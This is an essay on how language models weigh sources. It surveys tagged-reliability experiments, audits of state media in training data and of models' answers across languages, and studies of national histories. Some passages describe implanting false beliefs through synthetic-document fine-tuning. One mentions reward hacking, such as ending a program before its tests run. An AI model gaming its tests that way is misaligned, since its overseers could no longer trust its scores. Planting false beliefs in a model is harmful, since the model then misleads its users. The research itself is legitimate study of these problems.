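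The other explanation is that the model stores the two tags' definitions in slightly different ways and learns to retrieve only tag A's when it answers. To test this, the researchers took the model's internal state as it processed a question about an alias and trained a simple classifier to predict which tag had introduced that alias. The classifier failed when the tag had come first in the definition and succeeded when the alias had come first. Since the preference for tag A appeared in both cases, the model probably does not need to retain a claim's source to discount it. Such a model could give Manstein's claims less weight and still be unable to identify them as his for a user, and it would have no way to restore that weight if historians later vindicated him.

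The researchers find it helpful to think of the tags as having come to mean "true" and "false", but they point out that this reading would not have let them predict the result. They also ran only the second stage, with the words "is" and "is not" in place of the random tags. The model absorbed the "is" statements better than the "is not" statements when asked who an alias was, but not when asked about attributes such as the person's country.

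The researchers also included second-stage definitions under a tag C, which the model had never seen. The model did better at giving the names behind the aliases with tag C than with tag A, despite tag A's perfect record. Perhaps the first stage mainly taught the model to ignore tag B, but that would not explain why an unknown source did better than a proven one. When the researchers merged the two stages into one, the model did better with tag A. If the two-stage result carries over to real text, a model would give a company's first press release at least as much weight as a report from a newspaper with a long record of accuracy.

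### TechNews and BusinessNews

In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' data, each alias had one definition, so the two sources never gave rival accounts of the same person. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) used sources that contradicted each other and a far larger model, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The researchers invented 60 chatbots and two news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, which described each chatbot differently. For 40 chatbots, the training data also included unattributed descriptions, which matched one of the two accounts. TechNews's reliability was the share of these that matched its account, and BusinessNews's reliability was the remaining share. After fine-tuning, the researchers asked the model what the other 20 chatbots did.

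| Reliability of TechNews | Answers that matched TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

These are averages over five runs. The model followed the more reliable outlet even when that outlet was wrong a quarter of the time. The last row is a control, in which neither outlet had a better record. The 60% may be due to chance, since the test included only 20 chatbots, or the model may have learned in pretraining to expect an outlet called TechNews to know about chatbots.

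*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) explains results like these as abduction, which is inference to the hypothesis that best explains the evidence. If the unattributed descriptions keep matching TechNews, the reliability of TechNews would explain the match, and the model can then apply that hypothesis to chatbots that only the two outlets describe. Historians reason similarly when they check a chronicler against surviving charters to decide whether to trust him on events that no charter records.

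But a charter is a different kind of evidence from a chronicle, while "reliable" in both of these experiments means only that a source agrees with other text in the training set. The ministry in the bridge example could therefore build the same record of reliability as tag A, just as it could appear truthful in Ravfogel and colleagues' analysis. Krasheninnikov and colleagues similarly warn that widespread conspiracy theories or misunderstandings could provide "consistent-seeming support" for falsehoods.

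### Measuring whether a model believes a claim

Berglund and colleagues' experiment tested only whether their model could recall a description. They also tried having it act as the chatbot that the more reliable outlet had described, but those early results were inconclusive. A model can repeat a claim without using it in any other way, which makes it harder to say what the model believes. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs that can simply be checked, and that conclusions depend heavily on which tendencies a researcher measures.

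*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring how deeply a model believes a claim by checking whether the model applies the claim to related questions, keeps to it when challenged, and represents it internally the same way it represents things it learned in pretraining.

They tried these measures on 24 false claims, ranging from the plausible (Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group) to the absurd (gravity follows an inverse cube law). Their main method was synthetic-document fine-tuning. For each claim, they started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which it is true. A language model then proposed types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, and specific examples of each, which it wrote and revised. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents, about 20 million tokens, mixed with an equal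 number of ordinary web pages.

One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. To test generalization, the researchers asked for smart oven code or an estimate of a bakery's equipment budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. For most of the claims, the fine-tuned model relied on the false claim in its answers, as did a model whose prompt merely asserted it.

The researchers challenged both models in two ways. They told each model that someone had just trained it on something false and asked it to answer from first principles, and they had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. The model with the prompt often gave way, whereas the fine-tuned model usually held on to all but the most absurd claims and sometimes tried to persuade its opponent. Longer reasoning made little difference. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B in the same way, then told it to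 question the reliability of its own knowledge and gave it up to about 1,200 tokens to do so. In one answer it noted that 350°F is the common advice but still settled on 450°F.

For the third measure, the researchers used linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal state. A probe trained on ordinary true and false statements classed most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. A stricter probe, trained on a smaller model that had learned 20 true and 20 false claims in this way, identified most of the false ones but missed the most plausible, including every invented event from after the model's pretraining data ended.

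This success is evidence that the model does not apply source criticism. All 40,000 documents derive from one description, so a historian who knew their origin would count them as a single witness. The model typically began to agree with the false claim after between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. With the number of documents fixed, a wider range of document types hardly affected its answers to direct questions but greatly improved its use of the claim in related ones. An official story that reaches a corpus as news, school lessons, speeches and memoirs has this kind of variety. However, nothing in the documents revealed their common origin, and a careful forger could deceive a historian in the same way.

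In another test, the researchers began with poor documents that contradicted one another, supported the claim only vaguely and contained leftover placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Making the documents consistent and direct greatly increased their effect on the model, while making them look real mattered much less.

### Who seems to be speaking

*Believe It or Not* also follows up Krasheninnikov and colleagues' work, using a model about 25 times as large. The researchers attributed the claims to well-known, credible people and institutions in one version of the documents, attributed them to believable invented ones in another, and removed names and affiliations in a third. None of these changes affected how far the model adopted the claims. Replacing technical vocabulary with everyday language reduced adoption on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear.

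This result doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier finding, because the two experiments differ in what the model could learn from them. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment, the model learned how reliable each tag was during fine-tuning, from hundreds of examples in which the tag was right or wrong. In Slocum and colleagues' experiment, the institutions' reputations came from pretraining, and all the documents agreed, so the model never had to favor one source over another. With 40,000 documents in agreement, a famous name may also have had little further effect. The test suggests that prestige adds little when the evidence is unanimous. It doesn't show whether a known liar's name would have reduced the effect, because no version used a source with a bad reputation or an obvious stake in the claim.

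Two later studies give reasons for caution about the belief measures. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, studied reward hacking, or getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, for instance by ending a program before its tests can run. Models that learn to do this can start to misbehave in other ways, but telling them during training that the hacking is acceptable can prevent this. Jose and Stastny tried to get the same effect by first fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The model passed their tests of belief, including debates with an opponent. But after it learned to hack, its misbehaviour scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had never seen the documents.

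The documents did influence later learning when they created a new association between reward hacking and particular ethical views rather than overriding an existing one. Training a model on articles about a ministry's dishonesty might therefore produce one that calls the ministry dishonest in every test but still learns the claims in the ministry's next announcement as fact.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained one model, Qwen3-8B, to accept any claim that appears inside a special tag in its prompt. After training on about 10,000 false claims, it treated new ones as its own knowledge in 86% of answers to simple questions, up from 9%. An answer such as "the provided facts state" counted as a failure, because the researchers wanted the model to assert the claim without naming its source. A historian would count such an answer as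 a success. Measures of belief depth and source criticism can therefore conflict, and a high score on the first may partly reflect a model that has stopped attributing what it says. In a later round of training, Sutradhar and Roger penalised attribution directly, which they warn makes the scores harder to trust.

### Track record and motive

The experiments with tags and outlets vary a source's track record, meaning how often its past claims agreed with other evidence. A learner can work this out from a training set by counting. Motive, by contrast, is what a source stands to gain from a claim, and a reader has to infer it from the source's situation. It can justify doubting someone who has never been caught in a lie. Readers of *Verlorene Siege* in 1955 had no earlier memoirs by Manstein to check, but they could have known that a court had convicted him of war crimes.

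The two also diverge when a source is honest about most things. Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran a version of their experiment in which tag A's definitions were correct for about 95% of people and tag B's for about 5%. The model absorbed tag A's occasional false definitions more than tag B's occasional true ones, even though question-and-answer pairs in its training data contradicted those false definitions and supported the true ones. The same mistake would benefit a ministry that reports rainfall accurately but lies about shootings by its own soldiers. If the lies made up 5% of its statements, its record would match tag A's, and a model that relied on the label would absorb them.

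A model could avoid this mistake by tracking a source's reliability separately for each subject. That would work only where the corpus contains enough reliable sources that contradict the ministry's accounts of shootings, which is least likely in a country where the ministry controls the press. It also would not help with a new ministry, because a model that relies only on past reliability has to start again with each government. A reader who understands motive, however, can doubt any government's first account of a killing by its own troops.

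No published training experiment seems to vary a source's motive while holding its track record constant. Continued pretraining on scripted state news involves a source with a real motive, but such text also differs from other news in style and subject. The most similar method is probably inoculation prompting, which Jose and Stastny tried to replace with documents. The developer adds to the training examples an instruction that openly asks for some unwanted behaviour, and the model then shows less of that behaviour when the instruction is absent. According to *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), the instruction works only if it fits the behaviour, and it seems to reduce the pressure on the model to adopt the behaviour in general.

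*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes this as explaining away. In its analysis, the instruction accounts for part of the training signal:

part explained = log p(response | prompt with instruction) − log p(response | plain prompt)

The remaining training signal is the original signal minus a constant times this quantity. If the instruction already makes the response likely, the model has little left to learn.

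Information about an author's situation might do the same for testimony. Suppose a model assigns a 5% probability to the statement that the army committed no war crimes when the author is unidentified, and 80% when the page has already named a convicted field marshal as the author. Naming him reduces the error on that statement from 4.3 bits to 0.3, and a smaller error generally means a smaller change to the weights. If he instead admitted a massacre, and the model had assigned that a 1% probability, the error would be 6.6 bits. In this case, a model trained only to predict the next word would learn little from self-serving claims and much from statements against interest, as a historian does.

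The resemblance may be superficial. The argument requires that the author's name come before the claim and that the model already predicts that generals will excuse themselves. An unexpected admission might also change the model's predictions about that general without changing its account of the war. Most importantly, a historian asks how likely the author would be to make the claim if it were false, while the training error depends only on how likely the author was to make it at all. A weather office's accurate report of yesterday's rain can be as predictable as a general's denial, and the model would then learn equally little from both.

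## State-controlled media in training data and in model answers

The Chinese government scripts some of the country's news. The Communist Party's Publicity Department or another central body issues the text, and party and commercial newspapers print it alongside their own staff's articles. A historian would discount such an article's praise for the government, because the government wrote it. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, traced this material from web pages through training corpora to commercial models' answers. Their paper, published in Nature in May, contains six studies, five on China and one on 37 other countries. They argue that the studies make a strong case together, although each one's results could have other explanations.

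### Government scripts in a Chinese corpus

The researchers began with CulturaX, an open corpus built from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on. They compared its 189 million Chinese-language documents with two collections of state-coordinated media: about 531,000 scripted newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022, and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political doctrine.

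To detect copying, the researchers measured the overlap in five-word sequences between pairs of documents. Two research assistants checked a sample by hand. Of the pairs just above the chosen overlap threshold, one assistant attributed 86% to copying and the other 95%.

About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, matched text in the two collections. By the same test, only 0.13% matched an article in Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that named political leaders or institutions, the share matching the collections ranged from 3% to 24% depending on the name, while for documents about football or the weather it was close to the average. The shares for political documents matter more, because a model learns about party congresses mainly from pages that mention them. The matches probably understate the Chinese state's influence, because the two collections cover only some of the ways it shapes what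 people publish.

### How copied text loses its source

Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news website. The ten domains with the most matches include the central government's own site and the Xinhua news agency, but also a biotech company, a machine manufacturer and a site for reading fiction. Most matching pages contain only excerpts of official text, often mixed with unrelated material. Some official text gets into the corpus because Common Crawl copies sites that have to print the scripts. Waight and colleagues think a more common cause is that standard official wording spreads across the Chinese internet, even without direct orders.

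This copying removes much of the information that source criticism depends on. The biotech company's page suggests the wrong author and motive, and a model that saw the page's web address during training would learn the wrong author. Filtering out known government and news sites would leave almost 90% of the matches in place. CulturaX had already been deduplicated, but official passages inside otherwise different pages survived.

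### Phrases that commercial models can complete

Commercial developers keep their training data secret, so the researchers tested whether the models had memorised phrases from it. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases most characteristic of state-coordinated media and 1,000 most characteristic of the rest of CulturaX. They gave each model the first ten words and counted the phrase as memorised if the model's ending nearly matched the real one. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the general phrases.

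The researchers checked whether official slogans were simply easy to guess by searching a sample of 9.5 million Chinese documents for every ending that followed each opening. They found only one ending for 44% of the general openings, compared with 6% of the state openings, so the state phrases were if anything harder to guess. Slogans also circulate far beyond the newspapers, so a model could learn them without training on a scripted article. The researchers therefore repeated the test with randomly chosen three-sentence passages from scripted articles that many newspapers had printed, and the models reproduced some of those too.

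Many of the general phrases came from a notice that Chinese websites put on reprinted articles to say that they are passing on information and do not endorse the article's views. The models had memorised this notice as well. Next-word training rewards a model for reproducing such a notice, whether or not the notice affects what the model learns from the article beside it.

Models usually memorise a passage better the more often it appears in training, so each reprint of a script makes a model more likely to recall it. Recall alone does not show that the script affects the model's answers.

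### Continued pretraining and its controls

Waight and colleagues tested whether scripted news changes a model's answers by using continued pretraining, which is further training of a finished model on raw documents. They trained three copies of Llama 2 13B, an open model that had seen very little Chinese, each on 64,000 examples from a different Chinese corpus. They then gave every copy the same English-language training in answering questions. A language model acting as a judge compared each copy's answers to 144 questions about China with those of the original model.

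| Further training on | What it shares with the scripted news | Answer to "Is China an autocracy?" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | – | Yes, the central government holds the power |
| General Chinese web pages | Language and length | Yes, under the Communist Party |
| Unscripted news from state-controlled papers | Language, length, year and broad topic | No, it has a hybrid system |
| Scripted news | – | No, it is a democratic country |

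The two control corpora separate explanations that an experiment on scripted news alone could not. Training on almost any Chinese text might make a model more favourable to the Chinese government, because of the general sentiment in the language. Training on the web pages measures this effect, since the researchers had removed documents that overlapped with state-coordinated media. Newspaper coverage of politics might also be more favourable than ordinary web pages, whoever wrote it, and training on the unscripted news measures that effect.

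All three corpora made the answers more favourable, so general sentiment explains part of the change. Scripted news had the largest effect. After only 6,400 examples, the model's answer was more favourable than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The comparison with unscripted news probably understates the state's influence, because the state controls those newspapers too. Scripted and unscripted news were also only roughly matched, because the topic categories were as broad as "business and finance".

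The control text could also mislead a model. When asked whether China's local elections are fair, the model trained on general web pages said yes and added that China has a multi-party system. The model trained on unscripted news also called the elections fair but mentioned that the government may influence the results.

The researchers found the same pattern with Llama 3.1 8B. The effect was strongest in Chinese and weaker in Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese. Some of the effect carried over into English. Answers about other countries changed much less. The effect shrank when the researchers translated the question-answering examples into Chinese. A commercial model would probably also change less than Llama 2, because its training data already includes a lot of Chinese text and because the text a model is trained on last has extra influence.

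This experiment shows only that the model doesn't completely discount scripted articles. Scripted articles presumably praise the government more than unscripted ones, so they could have a larger effect even on a model that discounted them by half. Measuring a partial discount would have required training another copy of the model on the same praise from a source with nothing to gain, such as a foreign newspaper with no ties to Beijing.

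### The same question in Chinese and English

The mixture formula from the bridge example predicts that a model's answer will depend on which source the question resembles. The language of a question indicates a source much more strongly than a word like "rioters" does. So if state-coordinated media influence commercial models, the models' answers about China should be more favourable to its government in Chinese than in English.

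In November 2023, Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in English and Chinese. They translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare each pair in a single language without knowing which answer was which. The assistants chose the answer that reflected better on the leader, institution or country the question was about. On 70 questions about China, they chose the answer to the Chinese-language question 75.3% of the time. On 191 questions about other subjects, they did so 52.8% of the time, which was no different from chance, so the model was not more positive about everything in Chinese.

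A model judge produced similar results on a larger set of questions. It rated the Chinese-language answer about China as more favourable in 69% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 73% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus. The percentage was higher for the stronger model from each company. Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but showed no clear pattern for Britain or the United States. Chinese public opinion about the country's neighbours might explain the favourable answers about North Korea, but patriotism would not.

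The researchers found the same gap when they tried real questions that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, 822 from a collection of ChatGPT conversations and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites. Half of the Chinese-language political requests they sampled from the ChatGPT collection were for text to use in school essays or work tasks, so some of the answers presumably end up in documents under another author's name.

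A model that weighed its sources should reach a similar judgment in either language, because its weights contain the same evidence. The gap between the languages is therefore evidence that these models adopt the perspective of whichever part of the training data resembles the question. It doesn't show which answer is more accurate, because the raters judged only how favourable the answers were. The English answers may get their criticism from English-language newspapers, just as the Chinese answers get their praise from Chinese ones. A critical answer in English may therefore only repeat its sources, as a correct answer about the Wehrmacht may.

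### Thirty-seven countries

People might write favorably about their own government in their own language even without state involvement. To test this, Waight and colleagues studied 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. They asked four models about each country's leaders and institutions, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with a press freedom index from Reporters Without Borders.

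Where the press was less free, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to those in power than answers in English. In the freest countries, the two differed little, or the national-language answers were slightly less favourable. If patriotism alone explained the gap, it should have appeared in free countries too.

The pattern mostly disappeared when the researchers used the same languages to ask about the United States and China, so it does not come from a generally deferential tone in languages such as Turkmen. The results were similar when the researchers replaced English with Spanish and, for three of the four models, with Chinese, which suggests that the pattern is not caused by an English-language press that is unusually hostile to unfree governments.

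The evidence is still correlational, and only ten of the 37 countries fall into the two lowest categories of press freedom. Models have far less text to learn from in some of these languages than in English, and developers may have put less work into fine-tuning them there. Censorship is another complication, because a government that bans criticism can produce this pattern without any propaganda. A model could discount propaganda as biased testimony, but censorship removes testimony that the model should believe. To allow for that, a model would have to detect that the text in a whole language lacks the expected complaints.

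Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence models most when it publishes a lot, repeats key phrases consistently, and writes in a language that is scarce in training data and spoken mainly in one country. These conditions don't depend on the institution's motives. In a smaller study of vaccination schedules, they found signs that public health bodies influence models in a similar way. If so, the same process spreads both a ministry's praise of itself and accurate advice about measles.

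### Newer models

The audited models date from 2023 and 2024, so Waight and colleagues repeated the main tests on models that were current when the paper appeared. The results, published as *Model Audit* on a companion site, cover nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. All nine gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The researchers report in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that the link with press freedom also holds for GPT-5.5.

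According to *Memorization Evidence*, newer and larger models also complete more of the state phrases. A change in method may explain some of that increase, because the researchers told only the newer models to continue the text without comment. The new audits leave out questions that a model refused to answer. In the *Cross-National Audit*, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 34% of the questions and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5%, so DeepSeek's results come from a more selective set of answers.

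A small gap between languages can mean that a model has weighed its sources, or that one side's account has prevailed in every language. DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answers about China were more favourable than its English ones in only 59% of comparisons, but its English answers were already strongly favourable. For example, they described China's legal system as fundamentally fair. In the *Cross-Model Audit*, which compared models within the same language, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both Chinese and English.

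### Developers and their home countries

DeepSeek is a Chinese company, so its model's answers may reflect the company's choices as well as the training data. *Do language models favor their home countries?* (Chang, Weener and colleagues, 2025) tried to separate these two influences. In March 2025, the researchers asked DeepSeek, GPT-4o, xAI's Grok and a model from the French company Mistral to rate six world leaders on a five-point scale.

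The developer's nationality alone predicted little about a model's ratings. Mistral's model rated Emmanuel Macron no higher than the others did. DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping higher than the three Western models did, especially when the question was in simplified Chinese, the script used on the mainland. But it still rated Macron above Xi and scored Xi slightly below neutral on human rights. Chang and colleagues suggest that Western media coverage of human rights in DeepSeek's training data may have outweighed Chinese coverage.

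They also found signs of guardrails, which are rules a developer imposes on a model's answers. When they asked DeepSeek to rate Xi and explain its rating, its intermediate reasoning included a reminder to avoid commenting on his domestic policies, and its final answer declared resolute support for his leadership. Training data alone could produce such a slogan, but the reminder points to deliberate tuning. Deliberate tuning is a much less plausible explanation when American models praise the Chinese government mainly in Chinese, since their developers have no obvious reason to want that.

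In a second experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o and DeepSeek how favourably to regard a leader and then asked whether they agreed with false statements about that leader. The more favourable the assigned attitude, the more both models agreed with flattering falsehoods. The assigned attitude affected agreement with hostile falsehoods less, particularly in GPT-4o, perhaps because of safeguards against abusive content. Self-serving testimony is usually flattering, so such safeguards would do little to stop models from agreeing with it. The test used only one flattering and one hostile statement per leader (the flattering one about Vladimir Putin was that he rides bears). None of the statements was attributed to a speaker whose motives the models could have considered.

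### State media in 114 languages

Waight and colleagues measured state media in training data in only one language. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) covered many more in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*. They searched FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two large open corpora, for pages from the websites of known state media outlets, and collected 118 million articles. Their definition of state media includes public broadcasters such as the BBC, so they used an existing database to separate editorially independent outlets from those under government control. The table gives some of their results.

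| Language | State media's share of all pages | Part of that share from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Turkmen | 8.3% | 62.8% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |
| Russian | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Chinese | 0.2% | 74.8% |

(The remainder is not always independent, because the database has no label for some outlets.)

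The Chinese figure is an eighth of the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found. The two teams used different corpora and defined state media differently, but a large part of the difference probably comes from copying. Li and colleagues identified pages by their web address, so they missed official text copied onto other sites, such as a biotech company's. If Waight and colleagues had counted only matches on known government and news sites, their figure would have been 0.2%. The reach of state media in Uyghur or Belarusian may also be greater than the table shows.

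State media make up less than 1% of English pages, but the share of those pages that came from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The sharpest rise came after mid-2024, mainly because independent outlets began to block the programs that collect web pages for corpora. Under the database's 2022 classifications, both shares are lower, at 33% and 82%, partly because the database moved the US agency that runs Voice of America from independent to controlled in 2025.

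The standard way to correct for a slanted source is to compare it with one slanted the other way, but a model cannot do this with sources that are no longer in its training corpus. Private newspapers, which Li and colleagues did not count, may fill some of the gap in English, though languages with few private publishers online may have no substitute.

Even when both sides of a conflict publish, one can publish far more than the other. In the part of the dataset that Li and colleagues examined most closely, state-controlled Russian outlets had about 216,000 English-language articles and state-controlled Ukrainian outlets had about 4,000. The outlets also describe the same events differently, with Russian ones writing that Crimea "rejoined" Russia and Ukrainian ones that Russia "annexed" it. A user who chooses either verb can steer the model toward that side's account.

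### Retrieval from state media

Many AI systems use retrieval, searching for relevant documents and adding them to the prompt before the model answers. Li and colleagues used 720 questions about 251 disputed territories to test how state media affect such a system. The questions were in English and the languages of the countries involved, and the model had to choose which claimant each territory belonged to. All four models tested, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, are several generations old.

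When the system searched only state media from the country whose language the question was in, its answers moved towards that country's claims. English-language articles, which governments write for foreign readers, had a stronger effect than articles in the country's own language. The English articles may be more slanted, or models may accept claims in English more readily. The experiment could not separate these two explanations.

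Li and colleagues also had the system search the state media of all the claimants together, which is close to the Scandinavian remedy. The answers were then more consistent across languages and showed less national bias, but they agreed less with Wikipedia, the study's standard of accuracy, than under any other arrangement. Wikipedia is a debatable standard where ownership is in dispute, and using it favours a system that searches Wikipedia itself. The study varied the articles supplied to the models but not their information about the outlets, so the results cannot show whether a model would discount an outlet it had identified as a government's mouthpiece.

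### What a careful reader could have noticed

A person who saw official text only on the biotech company's page, even a historian, might also be misled. If nothing on a page reveals who wrote it, accepting its claims is a factual mistake but hardly a failure of source criticism. Some of the influence that Waight and colleagues measured probably comes from such pages.

A historian with the whole corpus could do much better, because finding the same paragraph in dozens of newspapers would suggest a common original. A model is also trained on every copy, but usually in separate batches, and it can predict each one well without learning that they have the same author.

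The wording of state media also often reveals its origin. One phrase that the models memorised urges readers to strengthen the "Four Consciousnesses" and achieve the "Two Upholds", which anyone who follows Chinese politics would recognise as party language. A model that can complete such a phrase has learned at least something about the style of official text. It could use that knowledge to discount what the text claims, though pretraining does not require it to. Nobody seems to have tested whether scripted articles influence a model less with their slogans intact than when rewritten in neutral prose.

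The answers from the Llama 2 experiment also lack attribution. After training on scripted news, the model stated that China is a democratic country, whereas a historian with the same material would have written that the Chinese government describes it as one. Waight and colleagues call this laundering, because the user receives the claim as plain information, without the name of the party that benefits from it.

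## National histories, victors' accounts and memoirs

Thousands of people, including textbook writers, museum curators and speechmakers, contribute to a nation's account of its own past, and most of them believe what they write. Langlois and Seignobos warned that an author may bend the truth for a country or a church. That motive is harder to detect than the obvious one behind the Chinese government's news scripts, because no single page is enough to reveal it.

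### Who invented the radio?

Russia celebrates Radio Day on 7 May because the physicist Alexander Popov demonstrated a receiver in St Petersburg on that day in 1895. Most other countries credit Guglielmo Marconi of Italy with inventing radio. A Soviet state campaign promoted Popov's claim, so a historian would treat Soviet textbooks as weak evidence for it and look for records of the demonstration.

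In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models in twelve languages about the radio and 20 other disputed inventions and discoveries. Some questions were open ("Who invented X?") and others named two claimants. Model judges recorded which claimants each of the 75,896 answers named and whether it acknowledged a dispute. Two judges agreed on 98% of the decisions about who an answer named, but no human coders checked the judges' decisions.

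Only 4.6% of the answers presented one inventor as settled fact and left out every rival. Encyclopedias describe many of these disputes, and the models may have learned from them to mention rivals. The models left rivals out more often when a famous English-speaking claimant overshadowed the others. For insulin, where most accounts credit Frederick Banting of Canada and few mention Nicolae Paulescu of Romania, 24% of answers named no rival, compared with fewer than 1% for the radio.

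The language of the question had a much larger effect on which rivals appeared. The table shows how often answers named some of the claimants and how many of eight kinds of official commemoration each has at home. The eight include a national holiday, a banknote, a statue, a place in the school curriculum and a state campaign.

| Claimant | Language of the claim | Named in that language | Named in other languages | Kinds of commemoration |
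|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popov (radio) | Russian | 85% | 48% | 8 |
| Bi Sheng (printing) | Chinese | 98% | 79% | 5 |
| Santos-Dumont (airplane) | Portuguese | 81% | 66% | 6 |
| Choe Yun-ui (printing) | Korean | 71% | 59% | 0 |
| Meucci (telephone) | Italian | 89% | 83% | 6 |
| Wright brothers (airplane) | English | 99% | 98% | 8 |
| Newton (calculus) | English | 100% | 100% | 0 |

To combine the results for all 49 claimants, Guey and colleagues compared the odds that an answer named each one. Popov's odds are 85/15, or 5.7, in Russian and 48/52, or 0.9, in the other languages, so asking in Russian multiplies them by about six. Across all claimants, asking in the claimant's language multiplied the odds by 1.80, after adjusting for answer length, question form, commemoration and the claimant's prominence. A claimant named in half the answers in other languages would therefore be named in about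 64% of those in the claimant's own language.

Each additional kind of commemoration multiplied the effect by 1.11, which would make it about 2.3 times as large for a claimant with all eight kinds as for one with none. This estimate is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.01, which would mean commemoration made almost no difference, to 1.22. Commemoration cannot be the only cause, because Choe Yun-ui has none and still gained 11 points in Korean. The length of a claimant's Wikipedia article in the language of the question explained very little. Guey and colleagues suspect that the wider body of text in each language is responsible, but they could not measure it.

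Official honours are a kind of self-serving testimony, because a country gains prestige from its inventors. If models discounted these honours, a Radio Day should not make Popov more prominent in their answers. But the audit recorded only whether an answer mentioned Popov, not whether it credited him, and a good Russian historian would mention him to Russian readers, if only to dispute his claim. Answers in every language also name the Wright brothers, who have as much official commemoration as Popov, but this could reflect strong evidence, American influence or both.

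A 2026 study by Buyl and others, cited by Guey and colleagues, found that models' portrayals of contested historical figures depend on who built the model as well as on the language of the prompt. Chang and colleagues found that the developer's nationality mattered less.

### Romania's past in four languages

A model can mention a rival inventor without taking much of a position. In *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History*, Cocu, Cristia and Dumitran (2025) made 13 models take a position on 14 statements about Romania's past, in Romanian, Hungarian, Russian and English. A professional medievalist helped them choose the statements. Each model had to answer yes or no, rate its agreement from 1 to 10, and write a short essay for another model to score.

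The models' answers in all four languages nearly always agreed that Romania's wartime Antonescu regime was responsible for the crimes of the Holocaust there. They differed more on questions that still matter to national pride, such as whether Transylvania, which passed from Hungary to Romania after the First World War, was predominantly Romanian in 1918. The consensus across models and languages favoured the Romanian position, but the Hungarian answers' agreement with that consensus was only 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1.

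Hungary's 1910 census found that a little over half of Transylvania's people spoke Romanian as their mother tongue, and the Hungarian government had no reason to exaggerate their number. A model that applies source criticism should therefore accept a Romanian majority when answering in Hungarian too, although it might reasonably object to the word "predominantly".

Some of the differences between languages are noise. When Cocu and colleagues put the same question to the same model in the same language four times, the yes-or-no answer changed at least once in 19% to 25% of cases. Models also often said yes and then gave a low rating, or the reverse. The Russian answers differed most from the consensus on the claim that the communist leader Nicolae Ceaușescu's early contributions to people's welfare were "irrefutable". This claim is a value judgment, and a slightly stronger or weaker adjective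 in Russian could change the answer.

### Five hundred events and their official versions

States have more to hide about massacres, famines and accidents than about inventors. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) presents HistoricalMisinfo, a dataset of 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions. It pairs a factual account of each event, based on mainstream scholarship, with a revisionist account that a government or political movement had promoted. For example, a tank of nuclear waste exploded at Kyshtym in 1957 and spread radiation across the Urals. The revisionist account follows the Soviet officials who said nothing or called it a small industrial accident.

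The researchers used a model to write eleven prompts about each event, including a plain question and requests for a textbook chapter, a museum label and a commemorative speech. Five medium-sized models answered them. Three judge models then decided whether each answer was closer to the factual account. The table shows the percentage of answers that were not.

| Model | Neutral prompt, majority of judges | Neutral prompt, range across judges | Prompt requesting the revisionist account, majority |
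|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 11% | 8–18% | 84% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12% | 8–28% | 81% |
| Qwen3-32B | 14% | 11–26% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21% | 18–33% | 96% |
| Mistral-7B | 32% | 29–39% | 97% |

With neutral prompts, models rarely endorsed the official falsehood outright. Even Mistral-7B did so in only 4.2% of the answers that fell short, or a little over 1% of all its answers. More often the models softened an event or left out the worst of it. Ortu and colleagues give the example of describing a state-engineered famine as "agricultural difficulties". Governments often mislead by omission in the same way.

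The type of text requested also mattered. Social media posts, museum labels, debate arguments and commemorative speeches fell short most often, and fact checks and textbook chapters were among the most accurate. People with a stake in how others remember an event write many of the speeches about it, so the mixture formula suggests that a request for a speech may prompt the model to imitate them. Simpler explanations also apply, since a 280-character post has little room for detail and a model given a debate prompt is asked for both sides.

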